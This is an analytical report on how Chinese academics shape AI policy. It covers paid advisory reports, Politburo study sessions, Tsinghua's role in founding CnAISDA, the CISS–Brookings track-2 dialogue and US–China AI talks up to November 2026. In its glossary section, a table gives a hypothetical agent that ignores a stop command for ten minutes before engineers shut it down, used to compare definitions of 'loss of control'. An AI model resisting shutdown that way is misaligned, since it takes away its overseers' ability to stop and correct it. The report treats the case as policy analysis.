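When a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost group, comments on an academic's internal report, some universities treat the comment as roughly equal to an article in a top international social science journal. Some research institutions have paid up to 100,000 yuan for such a comment, at a time when the average academic earned between 90,000 and 120,000 yuan a year. Since 2018, comments have also counted towards the Changjiang Scholar award, a national prize for academics. Internal reports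 also appeal to scholars in heavily censored fields, because the reports can count in their favour when they cannot publish enough.

In Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter*, Zhao and Ke Xiao report that universities submitted 8,878 advisory reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021. Officials accepted about half of them in both years. The figures come from a database for the humanities and social sciences, so they probably miss much of the advice from computer scientists. Acceptance also does not mean that any leader read the report.

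These incentives affect what scholars write. The General Office wants practical and urgent subjects that interest the leaders, and a scholar gains from a comment whether or not policy changes. It is therefore hard to get attention for a slow, uncertain danger from future AI systems unless a leader has already shown concern about it.

### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo holds a study session on a single subject about every six weeks. An expert lectures, the members discuss the topic and Xi gives a speech. Party staff choose the lecturer and revise the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. One lecturer in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The lecture is therefore unlikely to surprise anyone, and if a scholar does change minds, it probably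 happens while preparing with the staff.

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, with lectures by Gao Wen of Peking University in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Both are technical experts from outside the governance institutes that foreigners usually meet. Gao later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Zheng works mainly on computer vision and was once a chief scientist in the 863 Program.

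Governance scholars have lectured on other subjects at the Politburo's collective study sessions. Xue has lectured at three, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. The sessions continue, and CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) covers one from January 2026 on future industries.

### Who shaped Xi's remarks in April 2025

Xi told the April session that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also said AI could be an "international public good". Most of the speech covered other topics, such as advanced chips, basic research and industrial applications.

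Several observers suspected that Tsinghua's scholars had influenced the passage on risk. Two months earlier in Paris, CnAISDA, which advises the government and represents China abroad, had circulated a proposal for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Xue was lead author of a paper calling AI safety a global public good, and he belonged to the group of Chinese and Western experts whose Venice Statement used similar language. Scott Singer concluded in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of responses to the session, that Xi had taken the term directly from international statements of this kind. That June, Singer and his colleagues wrote more cautiously that the people around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

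Xue's paper and Xi's remarks differ in ways that make direct borrowing less likely. As the writer in ChinaTalk pointed out, Xue's paper treated *safety* as the public good, because reducing a danger in one country also protects others. Xi was talking about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries. Xi also used the Chinese word for "international", where Xue's group had used "global". The writer still found some influence plausible.

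Early warning could also have come from officials applying their usual emergency practices to a new technology. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, who work with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted similar mechanisms in the 2021 Ethical Norms and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Even this explanation partly involves Xue, who chaired the committee behind the norms and had lectured the Politburo on emergencies.

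It is also unclear how much had changed. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw mostly continuity with earlier statements. Xi did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence, and Zheng's speciality was outside the areas of AI that were booming at the time. Wagner and Zhou agreed that Xi had named no particular danger, but they took the word "unprecedented" and the full paragraph on safety as signs of greater concern.

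Without Zheng's lecture or the drafts, outsiders can't determine who supplied the speech's wording. But they can show that scholars with access to the leadership had already used similar ideas, which makes influence reasonably likely.

### Signed articles in party media

Leaders' speeches soon reach the universities in turn. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference on building a fair system of global AI governance, Xi (2026) asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. Twelve days later, the party committee of Jishou University in Hunan province used the speech as study material for the first item at its meeting.

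Many signed articles do something similar for a wider audience. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), published on the Global Times website, Zhang Xin quoted Xi's April 2025 sentence about unprecedented risks and called it fundamental guidance. Zhang then listed dangers that Xi had not named, including biased algorithms, deepfakes, lost jobs and technology that escapes control.

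An article like this defends settled policy, but it also makes a vague phrase more specific. Officials write such articles too. After the Party called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, a senior official in Jiangsu province called in *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". Readers inside the party-state can then cite the more specific wording, although its publication doesn't prove that the leadership agrees with it.

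### Brokers under tighter control

Most of these channels depend on people who can move between officials, companies and academics. Qiaochu Zhang's *Navigating the In‐Between Space* (2025) studies two think tanks that work between these groups, CISS and the industry ministry's CAICT. Zhang uses the idea of a community of practice, a group of people who do similar work and learn from one another. Each community has its own habits and vocabulary, so ideas do not pass easily between them, but a think tank on the boundary can help as a "broker".

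Zhang finds that both institutions connect the Chinese government, the private sector and academia, and sometimes foreign communities. They influence AI governance in subtly different ways because they are different types of organisation with different relationships with the government.

CAICT tests AI models and is close to an industry alliance, guided by the industry ministry, that persuaded seventeen Chinese companies to sign safety commitments similar to those international companies made in Seoul in 2024. A ministry can probably turn CAICT's test methods into a standard fairly directly, whereas CISS, as a university centre, first has to persuade an official that a foreign concern is also a Chinese one. Both have an opportunity to influence policy as brokers, but showing that they have done so would require tracing a particular idea from one community to a decision by another.

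MERICS is more pessimistic about how freely such brokers can operate, arguing that political control over think tanks has tightened since 2013. The authorities forced the Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-known advocate of market reform, to close in 2019. Under rules from 2017, a private think tank needs an official sponsor to review its activities, and it can lose its legal registration if the sponsor withdraws. At a Beijing seminar in October 2023, think-tank scholars complained that it had become harder to get permission to travel or meet foreigners, and that having to repeat official messages made them less persuasive abroad.

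MERICS draws on regulations, four case studies and public statements, and acknowledges that closed-door exchanges are hard to assess. It also warns against treating all scholars as mouthpieces. Zhou Bo, a retired army colonel at CISS, has argued in foreign newspapers that China restrains Russia from extreme steps such as using nuclear weapons. MERICS suggests that when a scholar appears to depart from the official line, this may be personal courage, dissent that the Party finds useful to tolerate, or a message that the Party arranged, but a foreign reader usually cannot tell which.

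A later study, *Crisis and resilience* (Xie, Ge and colleagues, 2026), analysed 69,154 articles from 2020 to 2024 and found that different types of Chinese think tank coped differently with geopolitical pressure. Its data cover public discourse, so they can't show what happened to private advice. Zhao and Xiao's figures are more useful for that. Universities sent officials five times as many reports in 2021 as in 2012, which runs counter to the MERICS account. Tighter control of public debate may have pushed some criticism into confidential reports.

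### Whether scholars change policy or justify it

The best-documented case of influence on AI policy is the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023. The CAC's April draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a requirement that was effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held round tables and published articles proposing specific changes, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. Singer and Sheehan found that many of the experts' suggestions appeared in the final version that July.

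This is much stronger evidence than the April 2025 speech, because anyone can compare the draft, the published proposals and the final text. It still doesn't separate the scholars' influence from the companies', or from the leadership's desire for growth when youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. That desire probably explains why officials were willing to loosen the rules, while the scholars helped them decide which provisions to change.

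The opposing view is that scholars mostly supply reasons for what leaders already want. The careful preparation of Politburo lectures supports this view, as does Zhao's conclusion that academics have adjusted their work to the Party's needs. ECFR, a European think tank, has likened one role of Chinese think tanks to what the French thinker Raymond Aron called the "prince's adviser", who gives rulers informed and moderate opinions where there is no open public debate. Such an adviser can change a ruler's mind, but the ruler chooses whom to consult and about what.

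Both views can be right about different stages of a decision. Leaders decide which problems deserve attention, and scholars then have some room to influence how those problems are addressed. Cases like the 1986 letter, in which outsiders put a major new programme on the agenda, seem much rarer, and none of the AI cases is as clear an example.

Timing is one way to tell advice from justification, but a publication date can mislead. In June 2026 CISS published *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, application and governance of AI in China and the United States"), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The Chinese and American presidents had agreed at a summit the month before to hold government talks on AI, so the volume looks like support for a decision already made. But Xiao Qian, who argues in one essay that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for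 cooperation, opens it with the growing discussion of President Trump's coming visit, so at least that part was written before the summit. Officials may have read an earlier version, or they may already have decided to hold the talks without it.

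## How Tsinghua scholars built China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities and research bodies. Tsinghua scholars went beyond giving advice and did much of the work of creating it. Singer and colleagues wrote the fullest account for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

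### From Bletchley Park to a panel in Beijing

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), and China signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". There, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it planned to test models for dangers such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack.

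Some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, which would give them a formal way to work with those institutes. The first public sign of this came in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. Several Chinese panellists there, responding to comments by Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were enthusiastic about the idea.

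### The party's decision and the rival bids

In July 2024 the Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, which sets economic and social goals for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". This was the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but it did not define the risks. The decision listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. None of this required a new institute, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership might care about frontier AI, and supporters of an institute could now cite a Party text.

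Several groups then sought to become China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety laboratory in July and Beijing's did the same in September, though there was no further news of the Shanghai laboratory by the end of the year, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute also appeared.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses. The name was therefore in use at least five months before the launch, and a scholar from outside Tsinghua was among the first to present it abroad.

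In October, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five Chinese bodies to foreign governments. It showed that choosing a single counterpart would be difficult, because three of them, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, already worked on evaluations, standards and international cooperation, which made each a plausible choice. The other two, I-AIIG and the national standards committee TC260, had narrower roles. CnAISDA later included all five except TC260, with I-AIIG joining as part of Tsinghua.

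In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the ten founding members, though a few Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or China had failed to create a suitable body in time.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. I-AIIG organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another member of the network. Xue Lan chaired it and Andrew Yao spoke. The foreign speakers included Tegmark, who had been on the Beijing panel eight months earlier. Xue told the audience that the new body was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in dialogue with the other institutes, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association"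 Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Fu Ying of Tsinghua, a former vice foreign minister, became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not list her. She wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it had government support.

At the event, CnAISDA circulated six proposals for international cooperation. They made the UN the central platform, as Beijing usually does, but gave AI safety institutes an active role. The proposals also covered terrorist misuse of AI, shared safety standards and help for developing countries.

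The English and Chinese versions differ on the most ambitious proposal. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text proposes only early warning about such systems, without thresholds. A threshold is much more demanding, because somebody has to define it, measure it and decide what happens when a model crosses it. The Chinese wording is also closer to what Xi said about early warning that April.

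### A network with a Tsinghua address

CnAISDA's eight members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry, is an unusual member because it works mainly on industrial development and had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the "development" side among members more concerned with safety. The municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, though Zeng, who leads the Beijing institute, appears among CnAISDA's experts through his post at the Academy of Sciences.

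A network let the government support all of these institutions without choosing one, and left it free to give any of them testing or regulatory powers later. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several of the side events, describes a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. It says this might reflect a lack of unified leadership among the institutes and a government that had not made up its mind. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing one institution. China was also following Canada, France and India in building its institute out of existing organisations.

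CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. The network has no office of its own, and Tsinghua was the natural host because Yao, Xue and Fu all worked there. They could also staff a secretariat if the network ever created one.

CnAISDA does not test models. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI do, under their own names. Some of their tests are political and check whether a model produces content that the authorities dislike, while others are about safety, such as whether it would help a user make dangerous chemicals. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget. Its website existed only in English, which suggests that its intended audience was foreign.

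### Whose success it was

Singer and colleagues call the launch a significant victory for a group of "policy entrepreneurs", political science's term for people who put their time and reputation into getting an idea adopted. The sequence of events supports this view, since several of the same people signed international warnings about AI, discussed a Chinese institute and then appeared on its behalf in Paris.

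The Tsinghua scholars probably had real influence over what CnAISDA stood for. Its first document included existential risk, while France and India had announced their institutes the month before without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. A ministry that only wanted to take part in foreign meetings had little need to include existential risk.

It is harder to show that the Tsinghua scholars caused the decision to create the new body. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government had supported it, though they thought it might be the NDRC, the economic planning agency. They also caution that the leadership may have mainly wanted a place in global discussions, rather than being deeply concerned about safety. Geopolitechs lends this some support, reporting that the Chinese delegation in Paris believed the United States had long tried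 to isolate China from AI governance. After the November meeting, Beijing had a reason to want a counterpart whether or not it shared the scholars' fears. If a place in global discussions was the main motive, the scholars succeeded by offering the state something it wanted for other reasons, and the new body would probably be more active abroad than at home.

### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's next major public event was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the NDRC, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had confirmed this in public before. His appearance fits the Carnegie guess about the NDRC but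 doesn't prove that the NDRC supervises the network.

The session also produced CnAISDA's most concrete result, a framework of seven voluntary commitments for companies. CAICT led the work, which revised the pledges that an industry alliance had published in December 2024 with seventeen signatories. Companies promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose their models' limits. The revision added a promise of international exchange and a broader one to assess misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but dropped the earlier mention of AI agents and robots. The full text, which the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss republished from CAICT, sets no numerical limits or penalties and lets companies define their own "realistic" risk baselines.

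The list of signatories is in dispute. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer. Singer and his co-authors later wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek stayed on the original list without endorsing the revision. Checking whether companies keep their promises is a more serious problem. CAICT had collected 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to show what any one company did.

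CnAISDA was much less visible over the following year. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the Chinese delegation at the February 2026 summit as smaller and quieter than the one in Paris. I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) covers what officials and I-AIIG staff did there, including a dialogue on frontier AI safety, but does not mention CnAISDA. In March, CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua where the Safe AI Forum presented research on international agreements about extreme risks and ways to verify them. I-AIIG hosted the meeting, according to its *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026).

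On 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names no foreign safety institute among the guests and reports no agreement. It lists the same eight CnAISDA members as in February 2025, still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and does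 not mention a secretariat, budget or legal mandate.

### The expectations of 2025

A writer in Geopolitechs expected CnAISDA mainly to represent China in dialogues and to be unlikely to test models in the short term, a forecast that has held up well. Eighteen months later, its members were still doing the testing. CAICT invited companies to register for its own 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the Asia Society listed CnAISDA among at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety and concluded that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

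As an early test of the network's influence at home, Singer and colleagues had proposed looking at whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the July 2025 conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but his message was much the same as the year before, and the commitments were voluntary. A year later, in the same city, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. That was much closer to the scholars' concerns, but other Chinese experts had been warning of the same danger for years, so it is impossible to isolate CnAISDA's influence.

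It has had to compete with ministries to serve as a diplomatic channel. When the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, Sheehan expected the NDRC or the foreign ministry to lead the Chinese side. Joint testing with American institutions faces another obstacle, because in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it.

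The supervision system that the Party promised in July 2024 is also taking shape largely elsewhere. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chairs TC260's AI safety group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The other three come from the police ministry's research institute and two state cybersecurity bodies. The system is evidently unfinished, since the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

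Zhou and Wei both appear among the leading figures on CnAISDA's website. This fits another prediction by Singer and colleagues, that the network would matter mostly by raising its members' standing. But Zhou already ran one of China's main AI laboratories and Wei worked for the country's best-connected testing body, so they might well have received these posts without the network.

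## The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue on AI and security

Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began a private "track 2" dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. It gave Tsinghua a channel to American experts on military AI more than five years before CnAISDA, whose founders wanted a way to talk to foreign AI safety institutes. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The Chinese and American governments first held their own AI talks in May 2024, and participants on both sides have presented the private dialogue as groundwork for the official one.

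### CISS and Fu Ying

Tsinghua established CISS on 7 November 2018. CISS says one of its two objectives is to follow changes in world affairs and offer suggestions to policymakers. Since 2023 it has run an annual survey of Chinese public opinion on international security. In December 2025 it held a symposium in Beijing with the International Committee of the Red Cross on technology in humanitarian work.

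AI was among its subjects from the first year. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) credit the American dialogue with giving the centre a stable team of researchers from several disciplines. Talks with European and South-East Asian think tanks followed.

Fu Ying chaired CISS when the dialogue began. She had spent most of her career in the foreign ministry, serving as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain and then as a vice minister from 2009 to 2013. She next chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and remained on it as a vice-chair in 2019.

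Her counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. He left Brookings in 2022.

Fu explained her reasons at a public session in December 2020, which CISS (2020) summarised. She said that countries had agreed too late on how to govern nuclear weapons and had neglected cybersecurity in its early years. She wanted rules for AI-enabled weapons to stay ahead of the technology. Her model was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control. Allen worried about a runaway arms race and hoped that governments as well as private experts would take up the project's questions.

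### How a round runs

Two private organizations funded the project: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) names both. Ryan Hass led the American team, and Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023. A Berggruen vice president also spoke at the project's public session in December 2020.

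CISS and Brookings jointly decide the venue, topics, format and participants. They have usually met about twice a year, even when official relations were at their worst. The first round took place in Beijing and the second in Munich, and the next three were online because of the pandemic. Later in-person meetings took place in third countries, which Hass and Kahl call neutral, though Germany is a NATO member. Munich was probably convenient because both rounds there coincided with the city's annual security conference.

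CISS describes the fifth round, held on 30 October 2021, most fully. More than 20 people joined by video. After welcoming remarks from Fu and Allen, Hass chaired a session in which the two teams compared their definitions of military AI terms. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead, from the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology, chaired the second session. The teams worked through five hypothetical situations in which autonomous or AI-enabled systems might cause a conflict to escalate, and each side explained its view of them. Both stressed that such weapons need safety mechanisms at every stage from development to use.

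The teams invented cases partly because, according to Xiao and Zhu, there were few real examples of AI in military use to discuss. Invented cases also have a diplomatic advantage, since an officer can say how a fictional commander might respond without describing any actual plan.

Both think tanks invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and told their governments how the project was going. CISS can therefore also use the dialogue to advise its government, and its reports have the added appeal of first-hand information about what Americans think.

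The dialogue's scope has widened over the years. The teams first discussed how AI-enabled weapons identify targets, whether they can comply with international law, and how secure their data and software are. They later discussed confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, which make one state less likely to misread another. Their scenarios came to include autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders. By February 2025, when the teams met in Munich for the 12th round, they were defining terms for AI risk in general.

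Xiao and Zhu admit that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as trust between the countries declined, and publication was also slow. At the fifth round, some experts wanted the next phase to turn the project's research into something the public could use. Much of the work published since then consists of definitions.

### Two glossaries

The American and Chinese experts wrote separate, parallel glossaries. According to Brookings, the purpose was to let each side understand exactly what the other meant. Separate glossaries leave disagreements visible, whereas a joint one would have required compromise wording, which diplomats often use to cover them.

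The nine-page American document has entries ranging from "robots" and "neural networks" to "meaningful human control", and some, such as "intelligent cluster", look like translations of Chinese military terms. The most useful entry may be "chain of decision", which covers identifying a target, confirming it, authorising action, confirming the decision, ending the task and resetting it. A promise that "a human decides" could refer to any one of these steps, so two governments could both make it and build very different weapons.

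The "consensus on 25 terms" that Xiao and Zhu report probably means that the definitions were close enough for both teams to work with. It can't mean a single agreed text, since each side wrote its own definitions.

The teams continued to disagree about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. An autonomous system acts without further human input, and an intelligent one uses AI to interpret information. A naval mine can be autonomous without any AI, while software that recommends targets may use very advanced AI but do nothing until an officer approves. A treaty on only "autonomous" or only "intelligent" weapons would therefore cover just one of the two. Xiao and Zhu suggest classifying weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence.

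The term "loss of control" shows a similar gap, with later and broader consequences. In Munich in 2025, the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms and each defined nine of them. CISS returned to "loss of control" in a January 2026 paper, where it began by noting that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. The table compares the general Chinese understanding, as CISS reports it, with the meaning most common in English-language work on AI risk, which is not necessarily the Brookings team's own definition.

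| | Chinese understanding, according to CISS | Common sense in English-language AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | The opposite of control: any situation that falls short of whatever threshold defines control | People can no longer correct or stop an AI system |
| An agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes before engineers shut it down | Probably counts, if control requires prompt obedience | Probably a serious incident, but not a loss of control |

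The example is hypothetical, but it matters to any agreement that requires one country to warn the other. Warnings might be frequent and mostly minor under the Chinese sense of the term, but might come too late to help under the narrower one.

### The official talks, 2024–2026

The next table sets the dates of the private dialogue beside those of the government talks.

| Date | Brookings and CISS | The two governments |
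|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round, Beijing | |
| October 2021 | Fifth round, online | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to set up AI talks |
| February 2024 | Nine rounds completed | |
| May 2024 | | First AI talks, Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Leaders' statement on nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | 12th round, Munich | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to resume AI talks |
| June 2026 | 14 rounds completed | |
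| September 2026 | | AI discussed in trade consultations; leaders agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | | Leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen; next dialogue session due |

According to the Chinese account of the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024, translated by Geopolitechs, China and the United States each presented their views of AI risks and their own measures, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. They reached no agreement beyond reaffirming what their leaders had already said.

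In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. But according to the Chinese account, the delegation led by foreign ministry official Yang Tao also included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator, all of which work on AI. The problem may have been which delegates spoke, or what Beijing had authorised them to discuss.

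Six months later, the two presidents made the period's only substantive commitment. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI. The nuclear commitment covers the decision to use a weapon but not the software that detects an incoming missile or suggests a response, although either could influence that decision. Sun Chenghao of CISS paraphrases the commitment more broadly, as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, and some later proposals to extend it start from that reading.

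MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

The official talks then lapsed. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI, but they agreed to resume talks only at the leaders' Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue but did not adopt his description of it.

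In September the leaders agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The American term is misleading because most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. The governments had started their dialogue with different names for its subject, despite seven years of private work on terminology.

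The incident channel was equally vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

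### November 2026

In early October 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), based partly on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It listed three likely directions for the November session. The governments could agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. They could also include AI in a wider exchange that heard from more countries.

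American specialists hoped for less. At a Brookings event that month, Sheehan said a good result would be a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

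Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

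One finance website, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. If true, this would be the year's most important outcome, but it needs better confirmation. The Chinese account does not mention it, although Xi had good reason to publicise it, and it fits badly with Trump's remarks that day and his reluctance in September to add new guardrails.

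Writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue session as scheduled for November. AI was on the leaders' agenda at the summit, but that doesn't establish that the promised session took place, either then or in the last week of the month. No result of such a session is on record.

One reason for delay was that Washington had just tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The consultant George Chen thought both sides might prefer to begin with something easier, such as farm trade (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

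### Whether the private talks prepared the official ones

The timing is consistent with the claim that the dialogue influenced the government talks. CISS and Brookings had completed nine rounds before officials met in Geneva, and they could pass on what they had learned through the observers and the summary reports. In April 2024 both teams published accounts of their work that looked ahead to the government talks. Xiao and Zhu argued that track 2 talks could clarify terms, explore the legal basis for cooperation and identify risks for officials to discuss.

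But the timing is weak evidence that the private talks made a difference, because both governments had reason to discuss AI without a think tank suggesting it. By November 2023 ChatGPT had made AI an obvious subject for any meeting of the two presidents, and both governments wanted to steady a relationship that had deteriorated badly.

The subjects of the private dialogue and the official talks only partly match. The dialogue concentrated for years on weapons, which officials have mostly avoided. Before the Geneva meeting, Xiao and Zhu wrote that governments would find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and that private experts should therefore keep working on the military side. On this view, the dialogue was partly a substitute for official talks that were unlikely to happen. The Lima statement is an exception. Experts from both countries had stressed the role of humans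 in a crisis, but that position is common among specialists, and each president could easily have accepted it on his own.

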